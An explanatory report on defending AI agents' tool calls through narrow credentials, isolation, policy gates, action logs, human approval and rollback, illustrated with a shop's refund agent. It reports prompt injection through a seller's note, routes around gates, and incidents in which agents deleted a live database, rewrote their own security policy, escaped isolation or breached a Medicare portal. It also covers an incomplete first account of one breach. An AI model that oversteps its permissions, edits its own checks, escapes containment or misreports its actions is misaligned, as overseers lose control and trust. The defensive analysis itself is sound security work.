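Refunds are harder because customers have no right to issue them. The agent must use the shop's authority, and the customer's identity can limit only which orders it may refund. When employees delegate their rights to an agent, it can receive more than it needs. A finance manager may be able to pay any supplier, and an assistant with all her rights could do the same, even if it only needs to sort her email. Limiting the assistant's permissions to its task removes the rights it doesn't need.

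Handing work from one agent to another can also combine permissions that a company meant to keep separate. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described 100 agents that shared a Slack workspace. One agent posted about a fault in some code, and another changed the code without a person approving the handover. According to VentureBeat, the common standards for logins and tool connections cannot verify such a handover.

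### Credentials that expire

A permanent key works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that the agent's software obtains in two steps. When a customer opens a conversation, the software creates a task token tied to that customer and that agent. Before a refund, the harness exchanges it for a narrower token, which might contain:

```json
{
  "agent": "refunds-1",
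  "on_behalf_of": "customer 8812",
  "task": "5531",
  "audience": "payment-system",
  "allows": "refund order 4417 to original account, up to 49.00 EUR",
  "expires": "14:17"
}
```

The token's audience is the one system that should accept it. The payment system refuses any request for another order, for a larger amount, or made after 14:17. It must also track how much it has already refunded under the token, or the agent could refund the same 49 euros repeatedly.

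To estimate roughly how much expiry limits losses, suppose a thief can issue one 200-euro refund a minute. With a stolen credential that lasts 15 minutes, the thief can take at most 3,000 euros. With a permanent key whose theft goes unnoticed for a 48-hour weekend, the thief can take 576,000 euros. If the thief steals the token above, its limits on the order and amount reduce the loss to 49 euros.

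These limits help only if injected text can't influence them. If the model requests the token after reading a seller's note, the note may determine which order the model asks for. The shop's own code should look up the order in the customer's account and the amount in the payment record.

OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the model's context, which is all the text the model receives. The harness or a separate credential service can attach the token after the model writes its call, so the model has no key to reveal. VentureBeat describes a case in which an AI assistant did have access to credentials. In February 2026, a criminal advertised access to a British chief executive's computer for 25,000 dollars. The main selling point was the executive's AI assistant, OpenClaw, which had collected the company's production database and keys to other services in unencrypted text files.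 The advertisement was documented by Cato Networks, a security company that sells protection against such attacks.

Ending a task doesn't necessarily cancel its credentials. Another system may still hold a valid token, and cancelling that token won't stop work already in progress, so OpenAI treats these as separate operations. Companies also abandon trial projects and leave the agents running with their access intact. VentureBeat compared products from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks in March 2026 and concluded that none verified that a removed agent had no credentials left. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem, unless the abandoned agent can keep renewing them.

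### What a narrow grant leaves possible

The shop could give its agent any of these levels of access:

| Access to refunds | What the agent can do for customers | Worst refund still possible |
|---|---|---|
| No refund tool | Look up orders and pass refunds to a clerk | None |
| Refund tool with the `service-desk` login | Issue any refund | Any amount to any account |
| Refund tool with its own login, limited to original accounts and 200 euros per call | Issue small refunds | Refunds on many orders to customers who are not owed them |
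| Refund tool with a token for one order | Issue a refund on that order | One refund to a customer who is not owed it |

Removing the refund tool stops the agent from losing the shop money through refunds, but the customer with the broken kettle then has to wait for a clerk. If the agent keeps the tool with the narrowest token, it can refund that customer but may also refund someone whose kettle works. The token permits both refunds, so only a check on the particular call can distinguish them.

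Leong's capability tokens and CapLite's fixed list of changes both grant permissions for a single task. In tests, the tokens did not prevent unwanted deletions within their scope, and CapLite more than halved the share of tasks that agents completed. Companies that limit permissions this tightly need a way to extend them. OpenAI recommends pausing the task for a new decision, preferably one with a time limit, and warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can drive employees to less secure tools.

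Survey evidence also suggests that companies often give agents too much access. The Cloud Security Alliance reported in May 2026 that 53% of organisations said their agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said they never did. Unless an agent exploits a flaw, it can exceed its intended permissions only if its actual permissions are wider. In the Alliance's example, a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers emails one of them for a quote, which it couldn't do without access to email. The figures are respondents' reports, not measurements of access, and a company with poor records would miss many cases.

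### The Replit deletion

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for SaaStr, his community for software businesses, when the agent deleted the application's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executives' records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin later recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data during development work and called this "unacceptable".

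Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in the conversation and didn't change the agent's permissions, so the agent could still delete records.

The main missing limit was a separation between test and live data. The application kept both in one database, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined the two would share a database. If the agent had only had access to a separate test database, the same command would have destroyed only test records. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the missing separation was dangerous whatever the cause.

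Validating tool calls would have been difficult here because an agent that builds software often has a good reason to delete test data, and with a single database, a gate couldn't have used the database's name to distinguish a harmless deletion from a disastrous one. A gate could have blocked all deletions during the freeze, but only if someone had turned Lemkin's instruction into a rule.

Replit separated the databases after the incident. Its current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds the live data, and reads that data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the test database, including deleted columns, still reach the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so data could still be lost if the user approves a change without reading the warning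 carefully. The restriction applies to the production database that Replit manages, so a user who connects another live database would presumably have to restrict the agent's access to it separately.

A related fault lasted until June 2026, when Replit shut down the shared databases in its older system. Under that system, copying an application also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy worked on the same data.

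Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code or data. SaaStr doubts that this mode would enforce a code freeze. A freeze would be enforceable if the agent lost its permission to write files until the user lifted the freeze.

### Isolating files, processes and networks

Permissions become harder to define when an agent can run code. Suppose the shop adds a `run_code` tool so the agent can total a spreadsheet of returned goods. The tool's argument is a short program, and a gate can't reliably predict from its text everything the program will do. Isolation limits what the program can affect, whatever its text contains.

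At the file level, the shop can let the program read only the folder that holds the spreadsheet and write only to a temporary folder. It keeps the payment key and the customer database out of both folders. At the process level, the program runs in a container or on a separate virtual computer, without administrator rights, so it can't read another program's memory or switch off the software that records its actions. Limits on time and memory stop the program if it runs too long or uses too much memory. At the network level, the shop can block all connections, since adding up a spreadsheet requires none, or allow only listed addresses.

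If an injected instruction passes every other check and the agent runs a malicious program, the program can damage its temporary files and return a false total. It can't find the payment key, and it has no connection for sending customers' data to the attacker. The agent may still base a refund on the false total, so the gate should treat the program's output as untrusted.

All three levels have to work together. OpenAI notes that a tool for running commands, with unrestricted network access, can bypass higher-level controls. It also warns that a harness alone doesn't isolate an agent, because isolation depends on the computer or container where the work runs. An employee who installs an agent on an ordinary laptop may therefore give it access to all their files.

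OpenAI's example of a contained failure is a coding agent assigned to fix a bug. The project's files contain instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The project's rules block the unsafe changes, network limits help contain the attempt, and the agent is allowed to propose changes but not deploy them. The agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach the live system.

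Isolation can also fail. Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz* how OpenAI models that were supposed to be isolated reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026 through configuration weaknesses and a previously unknown software flaw. In September 2026, Nvidia introduced an open-source platform to prevent such escapes, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*.

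### Routes around the gate

The shop's gate checks calls to `refund`, but the agent may have other ways to move money. If `run_code` can read the payment key and connect to the payment system, a program can issue a refund without calling `refund`, so the gate won't check it as a refund. A browser tool could do the same through a clerk's open session. Ordinary tools can also move money as a side effect. If the shop adds a `cancel_order` tool and its payment system automatically refunds cancelled orders, the 200-euro rule on `refund` does not apply to those refunds.

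The shop needs permission scoping and isolation to close these routes. The payment system should accept refund requests only with a credential that the gate holds, and the agent's environment should have neither that credential nor a network connection to the payment system. The shop also has to identify every tool that can cause a payment and apply the limit to each one. It could enforce the limit in the payment system as well, where the limit would also cover cancellations.

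Agents can call tools directly if the gateway has the wrong settings, so VentureBeat advises companies to test whether calls go through it. The shop can do this by trying to issue a one-cent refund from inside the agent's environment without using the gateway. If the money arrives, the agent can bypass the gateway.

### An agent that changed its own restriction

An agent can also get past a restriction by changing it. Kurtz gave an example at the RSAC security conference on 24 March 2026. According to VentureBeat, a chief executive's agent at one of the 50 largest American companies lacked the permission it needed to fix a problem, so it removed the restriction from the company's security policy. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident.

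SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) gives a different account, in which the company gave the agent its security policy and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the restrictions. Both reports rely on Kurtz's talk, and neither names the company. CrowdStrike sells software for controlling agents, and the conference's listing, RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), promoted a framework for deploying agents along with the talk's "three critical failures". The story is therefore much weaker evidence than the Replit case, which both the customer and the supplier confirmed.

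If VentureBeat's version is accurate, the original restriction prevented the agent from making the repair, but the agent could still edit the restriction itself. Neither report explains why it had permission to do that. It may have used the executive's own account, which might have had the right to change policies. Giving the agent a separate identity would have helped only if the company had also withheld that right from it.

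VentureBeat recommends listing every agent that can change security policies, access settings or firewall rules, and flagging any that can alter its own controls. The shop should also check which agents can change the gate's rules or the record of past refunds that some of those rules depend on. If the 200-euro limit is in a settings file that `run_code` can edit, the agent can raise the limit and retry a refused 350-euro refund. The gate would then allow the refund and log it as complying with the rules.

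## Monitoring actions, asking people and undoing damage

If an agent raises its own refund limit, the gate's records show only allowed refunds. To discover the change, someone has to compare those refunds with the limit the shop meant to set. Action monitoring, which analyses records of what agents do, can reveal failures that every other check missed, but often only after the harm is done. A company can also have a person approve certain calls in advance, or set up its systems so that it can reverse them.

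### What an action log holds

Besides linking each action and its result to a user, an agent and a task, a log should record the relevant context and policy, the destination, and any approvals and decisions, as OpenAI recommends. For the refund that a seller's note redirected, the shop's entry might be:

```json
{
  "time": "14:02:09",
  "agent": "refunds-1",
  "on_behalf_of": "customer 8812",
  "task": "5531",
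  "tool": "refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-1043",
    "amount": 180.00,
    "account": "DE02120300000000202051"
  },
  "account_source": "seller's note",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "refund-up-to-200, version 7",
  "result": "paid",
  "payment_id": "P-77120"
}
```

The shop can use the rule and its version to see why the gate allowed the payment and which rule to fix. The result shows whether the gate blocked the attempt or the payment went through. A clerk can use the payment's identifier to find the transfer in the payment system. The harness should write the entry before it runs the call and add the result afterwards, so a crash in between still leaves a record of the attempt.

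The entry combines information from several places. According to OpenAI, a gateway's records show what the agent tried to do and with what authority, while the harness's records can often show why. Full conversations would show more, but they contain personal data, so OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions, and as little else as possible.

A log can also fail without anyone noticing, as happened with the audit logs of OpenAI's developer platform (OpenAI, 2026). In November 2025, the company split one service into several, and one of the new services dropped its log entries because a setting was missing. A second fault disrupted the monitoring of the logs, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in their volume. It opened an incident in February 2026, after customers reported the problem. The shop could catch such a gap by comparing each day's log with the payment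 system's own list of refunds.

### Patterns across many calls

Suppose someone with several customer logins claims these refunds in one morning:

| Time | Order | Amount | Account ending in | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 7011 | 190 euros | 2051 | Allow |
| 10:09 | 7038 | 185 euros | 2051 | Allow |
| 10:15 | 7102 | 195 euros | 2051 | Allow |
| 10:31 | 7127 | 190 euros | 2051 | Allow |

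Each refund is under 200 euros, and so is the running total for each order. A program that groups the log by account would find that refunds for four orders, totaling 760 euros, had gone to the same account. The shop could add a per-account limit to the gate, but only if someone had thought of this fraud in advance.

The simplest monitoring is a live alert, which applies a fixed condition to each new entry, such as "a third order refunded to one account today". Anomaly detection compares a session or a period with normal activity. If the agent issues an average of four refunds an hour, independently of one another, an hour with 12 or more would happen by chance about once in 45 days of continuous operation. The shop could set an alert at 12, but a thief who adds two refunds an hour would rarely trigger it. An alert at eight would be more sensitive but would go off by chance about every 20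 hours. A surge of legitimate refunds, such as for a faulty batch of kettles, would trigger either alert.

Monitoring can also cover the order of calls. An agent may have good reasons to read customer records and to send emails, but reading 300 records and then emailing an unknown address deserves attention. So does a series of refused calls followed by an attempt through another system.

A later investigation starts from a known problem, in this case payment P-77120. From that payment, the shop can find the call, the conversation and the seller's note, then search for other refunds to the same account. The search may reveal refunds that nobody has reported, though it comes too late to stop the first payment.

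### Detecting harm in time

Monitoring prevents harm only if:

```
time to detect + time to respond < time until the action is irreversible
```

The time to detect and the time until the action is irreversible are both measured from when the agent acts, and the time to respond is measured from detection. Suppose the payment system collects refunds and sends them to the bank at 18:00. If an alert about the 14:02 refund arrives after five minutes and a clerk needs another 30 to respond, the clerk can cancel the refund more than three hours before it is sent. If the system pays immediately, the same alert arrives too late to stop the refund.

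It may still prevent the next one. In the example with four orders, the live alert would go off at 10:15. With immediate payments, the shop would already have lost the first 570 euros, but a clerk who suspended refunds within 15 minutes would save the last 190. The shop can therefore reduce its losses by detecting problems faster or by delaying payments.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs, after failing to obtain non-public data from another agency. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to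 make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

| Canberra time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
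| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the same sequence of 18 June, August and 10 September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms the unauthorised access in June. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) puts the discovery on 11 August, which fits the documents.

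Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent got into the portal within about an hour, so monitoring could have prevented the access only by detecting the attempt within minutes. OpenAI had records of the agent's run when the breach happened, but nobody had examined them. It found the breach eight weeks later, when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face.

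Services Australia didn't detect the breach either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed notifying the agency because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

Even after that delay, OpenAI's first account was incomplete. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, it said the model had retrieved some, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. An earlier warning would have let the agency fix the portal and replace its credentials sooner, though it could not have reversed the access.

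OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. Kwon claims this allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Notice within 48 hours is soon enough to replace a stolen password, but not to stop a model from reading a file. Searching old records is expensive. The week before the hearing, OpenAI put the cost of reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at more than 500,000 US dollars a day, according to Information Age.

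In November, the Australian government accepted recommendations that include mandatory reporting of such incidents. Infobae notes that the announcement gave no deadlines or penalties.

### Holding a call for a person

Human approval avoids the timing problem, because the harness waits for an answer before it runs the call. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent, which writes code that calls its tools. A company chooses which tools need approval, and CUGA scans the agent's code for those tools before running it. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until a person approves. If several approval policies match, CUGA applies the one with the highest priority. A company can also configure automatic approval, which lets the agent continue without asking a person.

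CUGA has a separate filter that blocks forbidden requests before the agent starts work. In a demonstration, the filter stops the request "delete every contact in CRM" (a customer database). The researchers then simulate an attacker who rewords a harmful request to get past the filter. The agent writes code to delete a database, but the approval step pauses it. The approval step depends on the tools in the code, so rewording the request doesn't help the attacker get past it.

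The scan gives the reviewer less information when the code contains a loop. The shop's agent might write:

```python
for order in find_complaints("kettle"):
    refund(order.id, order.amount, order.account)
```

The tool's name appears once in the code, but the code could issue 50 refunds. A clerk who approves the code does not know how many refunds it will issue or where the money will go. Shlomov and colleagues do not describe a way to tie an approval to particular arguments. The shop could solve this by holding each refund at the gate when the code reaches that call, because every argument then has a value.

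On a benchmark of 26 business tasks, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B completed 82.3% with CUGA's policies and 49.2% without them. This improvement isn't evidence for human approval, because the five policies tested individually on those tasks all gave the agent instructions or warnings, and none held a call for a person to approve. The study doesn't report how often reviewers approve calls or how many harmful ones they catch.

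### Approving the exact call

A reviewer needs to know what a call will do before approving it. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is not enough. The shop's clerk would learn almost nothing from "The agent wants to use Payments." A better screen would show: "Pay 180 euros for order A-1043 to an account ending in 2051. The customer paid from a different account. The new number comes from a seller's note." Ordinary code should fill in these details from the call and its provenance record, because a summary written by the agent might repeat the attacker's explanation.

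The gate must then make sure that the harness runs the call the clerk approved. It can do this in four steps:

1. It writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format and computes a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the text does.
2. It stores the clerk's approval with the hash, an expiry time and a limit of one use.
3. When the harness is about to run the call, the gate computes the hash again and compares the two.
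4. If they match, the gate marks the approval as used and lets the call through.

Suppose the clerk approves a refund of 350 euros for the coffee machine, but the agent then submits one for 530. The hashes differ, so the gate requires a new approval. It should also repeat its ordinary checks then, because another clerk may have refunded the order in the meantime.

A hash covers only the text of the call. If the shop had a tool called `pay_batch` and the clerk approved `pay_batch("refunds.csv")`, the agent could change the file after the approval without changing the call. The gate would also have to include the file's contents in the hash.

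### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Most of the calls are harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. How people respond to harmful calls is a better measure, and in Anthropic's study of paid testers only 13.6% refused the dangerous command. Approval fatigue may partly explain this, since someone who has accepted dozens of harmless calls expects the next one to be harmless too. But some testers may not have understood the command.

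The number of calls also limits how carefully people can review them. If the shop's agents make 10,000 calls a day and a clerk spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews take about 56 hours, which is a full day's work for seven clerks. If only 40 calls need approval, one clerk can spend two minutes on each and finish in 80 minutes.

This is the main argument for requiring approval only for high-impact calls. OpenAI counts changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions as high-impact. It also recommends considering how hard an effect would be to reverse. The shop might hold refunds above 200 euros and any refund to a new account for approval, but let the agent look up orders without it.

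People probably catch more harmful calls when they see fewer prompts, but the approval figures don't show this. The shop could test it by occasionally giving its clerks a fraudulent test refund that the payment system won't execute. It also needs other protection for refunds below the 200-euro limit, because a thief who knows the limit will ask for 190 euros.

Someone must also decide what happens when nobody answers. For a refund, the safe choice is to let the request expire and treat it as refused. The agent can tell the customer that a staff member will look at the case.

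### Stopping an agent

A stop control has to work outside the model, because telling an agent to stop only adds text to its conversation, as Lemkin's code freeze did at Replit. The harness can instead block further calls. OpenAI advises removing the narrowest capability that poses a risk. If one refund looks wrong, the shop can suspend that task. If sellers' notes are redirecting many refunds, the shop can switch off `refund` for every agent and leave order lookups running.

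Stopping partway through a call can itself cause errors. Suppose the harness sends a refund to the payment system and shuts down before recording the result. When the agent restarts, it finds no record of the refund and issues it again. To prevent this, the harness can attach a unique reference to each refund and reuse it for any retry. The payment system then recognises the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay twice.

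An automatic stop is faster than a person, but it reacts to false alarms. If the shop suspended refunds whenever there were eight in an hour, it would interrupt legitimate work about every 20 hours even with no attack. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to containment measures that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. It also advises companies to decide who can stop an agent and what must happen before work resumes, and to rehearse this, before they give agents broad autonomy.

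### Undoing what the agent did

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, for example by restoring a database from a copy. It works best when the agent has changed only data that the company controls. Even then, if a shop restored its database from a copy made at 14:00, it would erase every legitimate order placed since. If a log includes the old value of each field the agent changed, the shop can reverse those changes without losing the orders.

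When an action has affected someone outside the company, the shop usually needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the first. This often leaves some of the harm in place:

| Action | What the shop can do before it takes effect | What the shop can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an order record | Discard the change | Restore the old value | Goods already sent to the wrong address |
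| Send a refund | Cancel it before the bank receives it | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Send an email | Delete it from the outgoing queue | Send a correction | The recipient has read it and may have copied it |
| Disclose a password | Block the message | Replace the password | Anything an intruder did before the replacement |
| Disclose a customer's address | Block the message | Warn the customer | The recipient knows the address |

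A compensating action can also go wrong. If the agent tries to correct a 20-euro underpayment by issuing the whole refund again, it makes the error larger. The gate should check these calls like any others, and a person should approve the expensive ones.

The shop can make some of these actions easier to undo by delaying them. If it holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, a clerk who gets an alert in that time can delete the message before it is sent. Holding refunds until the evening gives staff several hours to find a suspicious pattern, but customers wait longer for their money. The shop could limit the wait by paying small refunds to the original account at once and delaying only those to new accounts.

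## How standards and suppliers order the protections

A company that cannot set up all these protections at once has to decide which to set up first. Standards bodies, government agencies and suppliers have published advice on securing agents. Some list tool-call validation separately, while others ask only that an agent's calls stay within its authority, which a company could achieve in several ways.

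### Where validation appears by name

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025), compiled with more than 100 experts, lists security risks. Its entry ASI02 covers agents misusing legitimate tools "due to ambiguous prompts, over-privilege, or poisoned inputs", as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it. Each of these causes needs a different protection. For example, narrower permissions reduce over-privilege, and provenance checks help with poisoned inputs.

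Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* (2026), a guide from a security company, describes tool misuse as OWASP's second-ranked risk. OWASP's numbers, if they are a ranking, rank risks rather than protections. The guide lists validation third among five principles, after least privilege and human approval. It also describes an incident from December 2025 in which a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache and the assistant deleted the whole D: drive. A gate with a list of permitted folders would have refused that call. But the guide's sample code checks only the text of the path, so it would miss misleading links like those in Leong's test.

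AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has more than 50 controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One control requires safeguards that "prevent tool calls in AI systems from executing unauthorized actions", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. A supplier could meet this by removing a tool, isolating the agent or checking each call. A more specific control, listed as mandatory in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test the system's tool calls at least every three months. A buyer can therefore ask a certified supplier for its latest test report.

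Two catalogues of controls include the validation of tool calls. Secure Controls Framework's *Tool & API Invocation Controls* requires schema validation, rate limits, access controls and checks on outputs. *Tool Chain Validation and Sanitization*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, also covers which tools the agent chooses and the order it uses them in. A proposed internet standard, IETF's *Tool-Use Binding* (2026), would put a gate between the model's output and the tool, whichever company supplies the model. The gate would hold each call, validate it and record evidence before granting authority to run it. The draft expires in February 2027.

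### What governments recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It contains dozens of recommended practices. The practice closest to a policy gate is to "continuously verify identity and authorisation at runtime", with a central policy decision for each request.

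One scenario in the guidance shows why checking an agent's permissions only at start-up is not enough. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent continues to act on the permissions checked at start-up. The attacker then moves on to other agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies also recommend a list of approved tools, human approval for high-impact actions, and defaults that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. None of the practices specifically covers checking a call's arguments. A gate that confirms on every call that the agent may use `refund`, but never checks the refund amount, might therefore count as following the guidance.

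The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a shorter list in July, which begins with minimum permissions, human approval and monitoring. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reproduces more of the list, including an item on "validating third-party tools", which concerns vetting a product before deployment. A buyer who sees "tool validation" on a supplier's list should ask whether it means this vetting or checking the agent's tool calls.

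NIST, the American standards institute, has begun work on agents. OpenAI cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and an analysis of responses to a request for information about agent security. The analysis may shape a later standard, but a buyer cannot hold a supplier to it.

NIST also has a general AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. The AIUC-1 Consortium claims in a briefing that neither includes technical controls such as "tool call parameter validation", according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. This is plausible if, as the article says, both deal mainly with matters such as risk committees and documentation. But the article cites no clauses from either, and the consortium has an interest in promoting its own standard.

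Sanmi Koyejo, whose Stanford laboratory contributed to the briefing, acknowledges that no large long-term study has compared incident rates under technical standards with those under broader governance frameworks. A buyer should not treat an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence that a product checks tool calls, or assume that an AIUC-1 certificate means fewer incidents.

The standards and guides also draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources. The six agencies and OpenAI refer to OWASP's work, and AIUC-1 maps its controls to OWASP's risks. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) says he co-leads OWASP's agentic list, is OWASP's lead in a NIST consortium, and wrote a guide to the British government's code of practice on AI security.

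### AWS's five levels

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* sorts protections into five levels of maturity. The last column of this table applies them to the shop's 350-euro refund, which a member of staff is supposed to decide:

| Level | Protections AWS describes | The 350-euro refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | The agent has every available tool, and the model decides what it may do | Paid |
| 2. Emerging | The agent has its own identity and limited permissions, and schema checks cover values from users | Probably paid, because the model writes the amount |
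| 3. Defined | Calls go through a gateway to registered tools, and strict mode makes arguments fit the schema | Paid, unless the schema or the tool's own code limits the amount |
| 4. Proactive | The gateway denies calls by default and checks arguments against rules, and high-risk changes wait for a person | Held for a clerk |
| 5. Optimized | Simulated attacks and automatic checks test these controls continuously | Held for a clerk, with regular tests that the rule still works |

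AWS warns about a gap in Level 2. The schema checks there cover "user-facing parameters", so a shop might check the order number a customer types but not the amount the model writes.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* states most plainly that validation is a requirement of its own. It says companies should validate "every parameter passed to tools against a defined schema before execution", and rates the risk of not doing so as "High". It describes three main layers: strict mode in the model, schema checks in the tool's code and business rules at the gateway. For example, a shop could raise its refund limit before Christmas by changing a gateway rule, without changing the refund tool.

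AWS also covers what tools send back. It advises companies to remove internal details from error messages, because an attacker could use those details to probe the system. It also advises them to keep a record whenever a tool shortens a long result. Otherwise, the agent may treat part of an order history as the whole and issue a refund the shop has already paid.

The two AWS pages put the same checks in different orders. Schema checks come before strict mode in the maturity levels, but strict mode comes first in the steps for setting up validation, where AWS calls it the cheapest layer. Both pages list the checks in order of adoption, so a protection that comes late may still matter most. Human checkpoints don't appear until level 4, for example, but a shop whose agent can pay refunds needs one from the first day. Several levels require particular AWS products, so AWS benefits commercially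 when a company moves up a level.

### Starting from the possible harm

OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs starts with an inventory of their company's agents. The company then assesses what each agent could affect, which actions it could complete without another decision, and how hard those actions would be to reverse. Before giving an agent more reach, the company documents how the agent could fail and which actions need approval. The fourth item is to limit each agent's access to what its task requires and to have an independent check on actions such as sending funds. The company then tests its agents with malicious instructions and inappropriate tool calls.

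This checklist does not include schema checks. Elsewhere, the guide recommends checking a proposed action "against task scope" before it reaches the tool. This is closer to checking that the customer wanted the refund than checking that the amount is a number.

A shop that followed OpenAI's list would set up approval for large refunds early, while one that followed AWS's levels in order would first check the format of some arguments. OpenAI's order suits the shop better, because a refund to a thief can be correctly formatted and pass those checks. AWS's order might be better for an agent that mostly looks up records through dozens of tools, since malformed calls would be more frequent and each would do less harm.

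OpenAI comes closest to giving an order of importance by separating enforced controls from advisory ones. A payment limit is enforced, while a model that reviews calls and recommends escalation is advisory. OpenAI warns companies never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically. By that rule, the shop would rank a fixed refund limit above a model judge, however accurate the judge is. Neither AWS nor OpenAI gives measurements to support its order.

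### Adversa's rating of 100 agents

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents in ten classes, including coding tools, browser agents and customer-service systems. They used ten weighted factors to rate how easily an attacker could compromise each agent, and six to rate how much damage could follow. They then rated five kinds of defence. Only 11% of the agents had broad capabilities and strong defences, while 40% had broad capabilities and weak defences.

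Researchers found that 37% of the agents scored well on logging but poorly on the four kinds of defence that prevent or limit harm, and that 38% completed irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react.

These percentages describe the sample, not the whole market, because the researchers chose agents to represent each class rather than at random. The defence scores are also hard to check, because only 17% of the credit agents received for defences had public evidence behind it. Isolation was among the defences with the least public evidence, so the 37% depends largely on claims that outsiders cannot verify. Adversa AI, which publishes the rating, sells AI security, so it benefits when buyers conclude that agents are poorly defended.

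Neelou and colleagues recommend first tightening identity controls and monitoring outgoing traffic. They also advise buyers to reject agents that run tools without documented and tested isolation. They report that basic isolation cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, based on their own scoring formula rather than a count of incidents. Adversa AI's guide to tool misuse, published two weeks before the rating, put isolation fourth of five principles. A protection's place in a list can therefore be a poor guide to how much the list's authors value it.

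### What a buyer can ask a supplier to demonstrate

Neelou and colleagues advise scoring an agent once as the supplier ships it and once as the customer has configured it, because the two often differ widely. For the same reason, the shop should test a gate with its own tools and settings, then compare the gate's log with the payment system's records, since money may have moved despite a "blocked" entry in the log.

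| What the supplier should show | Test at the shop | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| The gate covers every route to the tool | Try to refund one cent through `refund`, `run_code`, a cancelled order and a direct request to the server | No payment without a decision by the gate |
| The harness refuses calls when the gate is down | Switch the gate off, then delay its answer past the time limit, and request a refund each time | No payment |
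| Missing arguments do not disable a rule | Leave out `account`, set it to null, then rename it `recipient` | Refused each time |
| Withdrawn permissions take effect at once | Remove the agent's right to pay refunds during a conversation, then request one | Refused |
| False blocks and delay are acceptable | Replay the shop's own legitimate calls | Both within limits agreed in advance |

The shop should pair each of the first four tests with a legitimate refund that ought to succeed. Otherwise, a gate that refuses everything would pass.

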